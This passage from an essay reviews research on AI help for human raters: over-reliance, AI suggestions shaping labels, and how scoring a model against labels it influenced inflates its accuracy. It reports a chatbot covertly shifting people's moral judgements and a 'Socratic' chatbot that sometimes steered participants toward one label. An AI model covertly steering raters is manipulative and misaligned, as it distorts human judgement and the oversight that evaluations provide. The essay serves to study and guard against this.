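Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, also found no consistent effect of a bonus when 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for emissions figures in company reports. People let more errors through when they had to correct the suggestions they rejected, so a rating form should not require a written justification only from raters who disagree with the AI. People who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than people who liked it. The sceptics who stay away from AI-run deliberations may therefore also be the people least likely to over-rely on AI.

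### The benefit disappeared with practice

When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment later, the pool of raters had more experience, and unaided accuracy on the hard sentences had risen from 67.3% to 74.1%. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004).

The study's most impressive figure is the 91.3% accuracy it got by combining the AI's verdicts with the majority votes of evidence-aided raters. The AI alone scored 87.7%, and the combination with unaided raters scored 89.3%. But the unaided ratings came from the first wave, while the aided ones came from a later experiment open to people who had already taken part. In the final wave, when both groups were experienced, the combined system scored 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with evidence-aided ones.

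There is therefore good evidence that people and the AI did better together than the AI did alone, but much weaker evidence that showing people the AI's evidence added a lasting benefit. The original benefit from showing evidence could also have been partly luck, since it was one of nine comparisons and p = 0.023 would not be significant after a strict correction for all nine. The evidence that showing people verdicts with reasoning misleads them is stronger (p < 0.001).

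### Which of these measures need a gold label

Nearly all of these results depend on knowing which sentences were accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the majority rating became its gold label. A majority vote is a sensible way to establish whether phosphorus fertilises algae, but for the father's promise it would only record which view most of the fact-checkers held.

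| Measure | What the evaluator has to know | Possible for the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The correct rating | No |
| Under-reliance | When the AI was right | No |
| Over-reliance | When the AI was wrong | No |
| Best confidence cut-off | How often the AI is right at each level of confidence | No |
| Gain in accuracy from combining people and AI | The correct rating | No |
| Match with the AI's verdict | The verdict and the ratings | Yes |
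| Switching rate | Each person's ratings before and after the help | Yes |
| Change in the rating distribution | Aided and unaided ratings | Yes |
| Time per item | When each rater started and finished | Yes |

The confidence score also stops being a measure of accuracy on the promise. If the AI prefers the first answer in 49 of 50 runs, its confidence is 98%. Researchers can check how often a score that high goes with a correct verdict on factual sentences, but on the promise the score shows only that the AI would probably give the same answer again.

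If people are by definition more accurate than AI on questions of human preference, as Jain and colleagues suggest, a developer should send the question about the promise to human raters however confident the AI is. The result then depends entirely on the human ratings, so it becomes more important to know how the assistant affects them.

Giving raters evidence without a verdict may not help on value questions as it did on factual ones. A quotation about algae bears on one claim, which is either true or false. An assistant helping raters with the question about the promise could quote only research on exhausted carers, or only research on lonely care-home residents, and so favour one answer without giving a verdict.

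### Suggestions on a subjective task

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested AI suggestions on a task that had no answer key but called for interpretation rather than moral judgement. In a preregistered experiment, 350 people made 7,000 annotations of excerpts from community conversations. The main set was 200 excerpts from discussions in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. For each excerpt, people chose which of 20 labels applied, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" or "Getting back to normal".

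Five people labelled each excerpt without help. In other conditions, five people first saw labels from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The labels appeared as "Suggested tags", as "Suggested tags from AI", or as options already highlighted on the form.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save annotators time. Unaided annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt, while the aided groups averaged between 66 and 79. The aided groups also had to answer a short question about the quality of the suggestions, which may explain the difference. Aided annotators on the New York set reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the task. But they did no better or worse on test questions with fairly obvious answers, so there is no sign that they actually understood the task better.

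People who saw GPT-4's suggestions also followed them closely. Schroeder and colleagues counted a label as the group's choice if at least three of the five people applied it. Unaided groups chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 suggested, while aided groups chose 81% to 87%. All five people applied a suggested label only 8% of the time without help, but 38% when the form already highlighted it.

GPT-4's suggestions changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. Unaided groups applied the label "Basing decisions on data" to 4 of the 200 excerpts, while groups shown the suggestions as text applied it to 19. A health official reading the first set of labels would think few people had cited data as a reason for their vaccine decision. An official reading the second set would think it was one of the more common reasons.

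The aided labels aren't necessarily worse. People can easily overlook a label when there are 20 to consider, and a suggestion might remind them of one that does apply. Without an answer key, the experiment can't show how often that happened. But having people review the AI's labels gave very different results from having them label the excerpts themselves.

Experts seem to be affected too. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), four policy experts assigned topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Their agreement with GPT-4, measured by Cohen's kappa (which, like alpha, corrects for chance), averaged 0.44 without its suggestions and 0.72 with them. Unlike the New York annotators, they worked more than twice as fast with help, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. These average speeds leave out one expert who kept getting interrupted, so they are based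 on only three people. Long interviews may also give annotators more opportunity to save time than short excerpts do.

Choi and colleagues also found that AI help affected what the experts looked for. In an earlier stage, two of the experts drew up a list of topics while able to see the AI's list, and the other two worked without it. The aided pair ended with 12 topics, mostly from the AI's list, and the unaided pair ended with 27. When all four agreed on a final list, five of its 20 topics, including policing and surveillance, had no counterpart in the AI's list. The experts had different documents, so the AI may not explain the whole gap. Still, a rater who has a list of considerations about the promise might stop looking for others.

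### Scoring an AI against its own suggestions

AI-aided labels can also make the AI look more accurate than it is. Schroeder and colleagues demonstrated this by scoring the same GPT-4 labels against two sets of human labels, treating each set in turn as correct. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's average score was 0.47 against labels from unaided groups and 0.79 against labels from groups that had seen its suggestions. On one label, "Health Education & Support", the score rose from 0.20 to 0.76.

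The same thing can happen with chatbot answers. Suppose a developer wants to evaluate an AI rater on 100 pairs of answers to moral questions:

1. The AI picks the better answer in each pair. Its pick matches the choice of an unaided human majority on 60 of the 100 pairs.
2. The developer shows the AI's picks to a human panel and asks for corrections.
3. On 25 of the 40 pairs where the AI and the unaided majority differ, enough people accept the AI's pick to change the majority.
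4. The developer treats the panel's majority as the gold label, since people have reviewed every item.
5. The AI now matches the gold label on 85 pairs, so its measured accuracy is 85% instead of 60%.

The changed labels can also lower rival models' scores. Suppose another AI rater matches the unaided majority on 70 of 100 pairs, including 20 of the 25 where the majority later changed. Against the new labels, it loses those 20 matches and gains the other five, so its score falls from 70% to 55%. The developer would then choose the first AI, even though the second was closer to what people thought before they saw any suggestions.

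Researchers can't detect the problem by measuring agreement between raters. Schroeder and colleagues and Beck and colleagues both point out that people who see the same suggestions will agree with each other more, and that researchers often take high agreement as a sign of good data.

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that nobody recommends scoring a model against labels it has influenced. But this can easily happen by accident when one team collects "human-approved" labels and another later uses them as a test set. The simplest protection is to have people rate a random sample of items without AI help and to score every model against those ratings.

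Taking the suggestions from a model other than the one being evaluated only partly solves the problem, because models can share tendencies. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the unaided New York labels but 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. Ratings that people made after seeing GPT-4's suggestions could therefore raise Llama's score as well.

### Giving raters opposite help

An evaluator can measure how strongly an assistant moves people without deciding which answer is right. The method is to assign raters at random to help that favours side A or help that favours side B, and then compare their final ratings:

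pull = share choosing A after help for A − share choosing A after help for B

Suppose 300 people judge the two answers about the father's promise. A third see an argument for the first answer, a third see an argument for the second, and a third get no help.

| Help | People choosing the first answer |
|---|---|
| Argument for the first answer | 72 of 100 |
| None | 60 of 100 |
| Argument for the second answer | 48 of 100 |

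The pull is 72 − 48 = 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 11 to 37. If 24 is close to the true figure, at least 24 in every 100 raters would give a different answer depending on which assistant they got. Compared with the unaided group, each argument moved people by about the same amount. If one argument had moved people by 20 points and the other by 4, the first might be the better argument, or the AI might have written it better.

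The evaluator can repeat the test for each kind of help. A bare verdict is a particularly useful comparison because it contains no argument that could affect ratings. If "The first answer is better" changes people's ratings as much as two paragraphs of reasoning do, the reasoning probably isn't what persuades them.

Some pull is reasonable, since someone who has heard only one side's case should lean towards that side. In a second stage, each group therefore sees the argument it missed and rates the answers again. Everyone has now read the same material, so the two groups should give roughly the same ratings. If a gap of 9 points remains, some people's ratings depended on which argument they saw first. An 80% chance of detecting a gap that small requires about 470 people in each group.

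*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment close to the first stage. Fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgement and four with a control chatbot without such instructions. The persuasive chatbot made their judgements stricter or more lenient, as intended, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. The control conversations did not change their judgements. Participants did not notice the attempt to persuade them and found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

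These effects are large, but the sample is small, and a chatbot trying to change someone's mind differs from an assistant trying to help a rater. Two weeks later the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations, so checking whether a change of view lasts would not have detected this persuasion.

### Rating first and hearing both sides

Having people rate each item before they see any help is a simple way to limit anchoring. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, though they did not test it themselves. Rating first also gives the evaluator an unaided rating from every person. The evaluator can use these ratings as the untouched sample for scoring models, and can count how many people changed their ratings after seeing the help and in which direction.

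Rating everything twice takes longer, and people may stick to their first answer out of pride, which would look like resistance to the AI. As with deliberative polls, the evaluator also needs a control group that rates twice without AI help.

Two-sided help is appealing on value questions because it doesn't tell raters what to conclude. The debate experiment gives it limited support. Raters who saw both cases were not misled when the AI was wrong, but they were no better off when it was right. Jain and colleagues review earlier research that found the same trade-off, in which showing people contrasting explanations reduces over-reliance but increases under-reliance.

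If a panel is split 60–40 both before and after a debate, an evaluator can't tell from the totals whether people weighed the arguments or skipped them. Counting individual switches helps. If 15 people moved to the first answer and 15 moved away from it, the debate had an effect that doesn't show in the average. If nobody moved, they may not have read it.

Someone also has to decide which sides to include. Giving each answer equal space seems fair when the panel splits 60–40, but with a 97–3 split it would make a very unusual view look like one of two mainstream ones.

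### A Socratic partner

An AI can also question raters about their reasons instead of giving them reasons. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd* (Khadar, Runningen and colleagues, 2025), 133 Americans labeled two short texts, discussed each label with a chatbot and then labeled the texts again. The chatbot used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and was instructed to ask for evidence, probe for gaps in the reasoning, stay impartial and avoid outside knowledge.

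One task was to judge whether a product review was sarcastic. The other was to judge whether a sentence expressed a relation such as "lived in", for example whether "Litvinenko died of radioactive poisoning … in his home in London" expresses that Litvinenko lived in London. Some of the sentences in the relation task had gold labels, but none of the reviews did.

Khadar and colleagues compared their results with a 2018 study in which people had discussed the same items with each other:

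| | After talking to the chatbot | After talking to other people |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their label on sarcasm | 6.2% | 11.4% |
| Changed their label on relations | 23.9% | 7.6% |
| Accuracy on relations | 53.5% → 64.8% | 47.2% → 48.9% |
| "Very sure" of their label (both tasks) | 57.5% → 85.3% | 65.7% → 66.4% |

People who talked to the chatbot became more accurate and more confident, but the accuracy gain is less impressive than it seems. Of the 71 labels, 38 were correct before the chat and 46 after it. The correct answer was "not expressed" for 45 of the 71, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have scored 63.4%, almost as high as the 64.8% people scored after the chat.

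Most of the changed labels on the relation task moved from "expressed" to "not expressed". These changes made up 18.5% of all the relation labels. Among the sentences where "expressed" was correct, the number labeled correctly fell from 18 to 17.

One reason, judging by the chat logs, may be that the chatbot sometimes misdescribed the task by insisting that a sentence must state the relation outright, when implying it was enough. One participant credited it with clarifying this requirement. In another chat, it stopped asking questions and told the participant that "not expressed" was the more accurate label. Khadar and colleagues report that such lapses were rare and that the chatbot corrected misunderstandings more often than it caused them. Better reasoning may well explain part of the gain, but generally pushing participants towards one label would have produced much the same score.

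The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. Confidence rose on the sarcasm task too, where there is no way to tell whether the increase was justified. The chatbot's most common type of message approved the participant's label, and one person compared it to an echo chamber. People may have become surer because they had tested their reasons, or because the chatbot kept agreeing with them. The study had no group that rated the texts twice without the chatbot, so a second look at the text could explain part of the change.

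A Socratic chatbot could still be useful for questions like the one about the promise, because it can draw out a rater's own reasons. Someone who prefers the second answer might realise, when asked, that they are thinking of a promise they once made. An evaluator should check whether the chatbot favours one answer by counting switches in each direction, then swap the order of the answers to see whether the preference follows position or content. Comparing the chatbot with a fixed list of the same questions on paper, as Li and colleagues did with their reflection exercise, would also be worthwhile.

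### Better thinking or mere influence

People may switch a rating because they understood something new or because they gave in, as with changes of view after deliberation. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports what participants wrote after an AI or a group of people disagreed with them on moral dilemmas. One participant agreed with the AI because it gave arguments about moral and ethical norms. Another, who had faced a human group, thought that frustration might have led them to side with the majority. A third reread the question and decided that their original answer was the more moral one.

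These accounts are worth collecting, but people often don't know what influenced them, as the experiments with slanted writing assistants showed. A rater who gave in to a confident tone may sincerely report that the argument was convincing.

A follow-up question can test whether a rater's stated reason explains the switch. Suppose a rater switches to the first answer and explains that the promise no longer binds because neither the father nor the child foresaw the illness. The evaluator then presents a second case, identical except that doctors had already diagnosed the father's dementia when the child made the promise. If the stated reason was decisive, the rater should now think that the promise still binds. A rater who picks the first answer again might have another reason, such as the carer's exhaustion. The evaluator can ask about it and change that detail next. If no change to the case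 alters the rater's choice, the stated reasons probably had little to do with the switch.

A rater who passes this test has adopted a reason and applies it consistently. People who disagree about the promise will also disagree about whether that reason is good. Even if every rater passes, an AI that gives them all the same reason could move the whole panel towards its own view.
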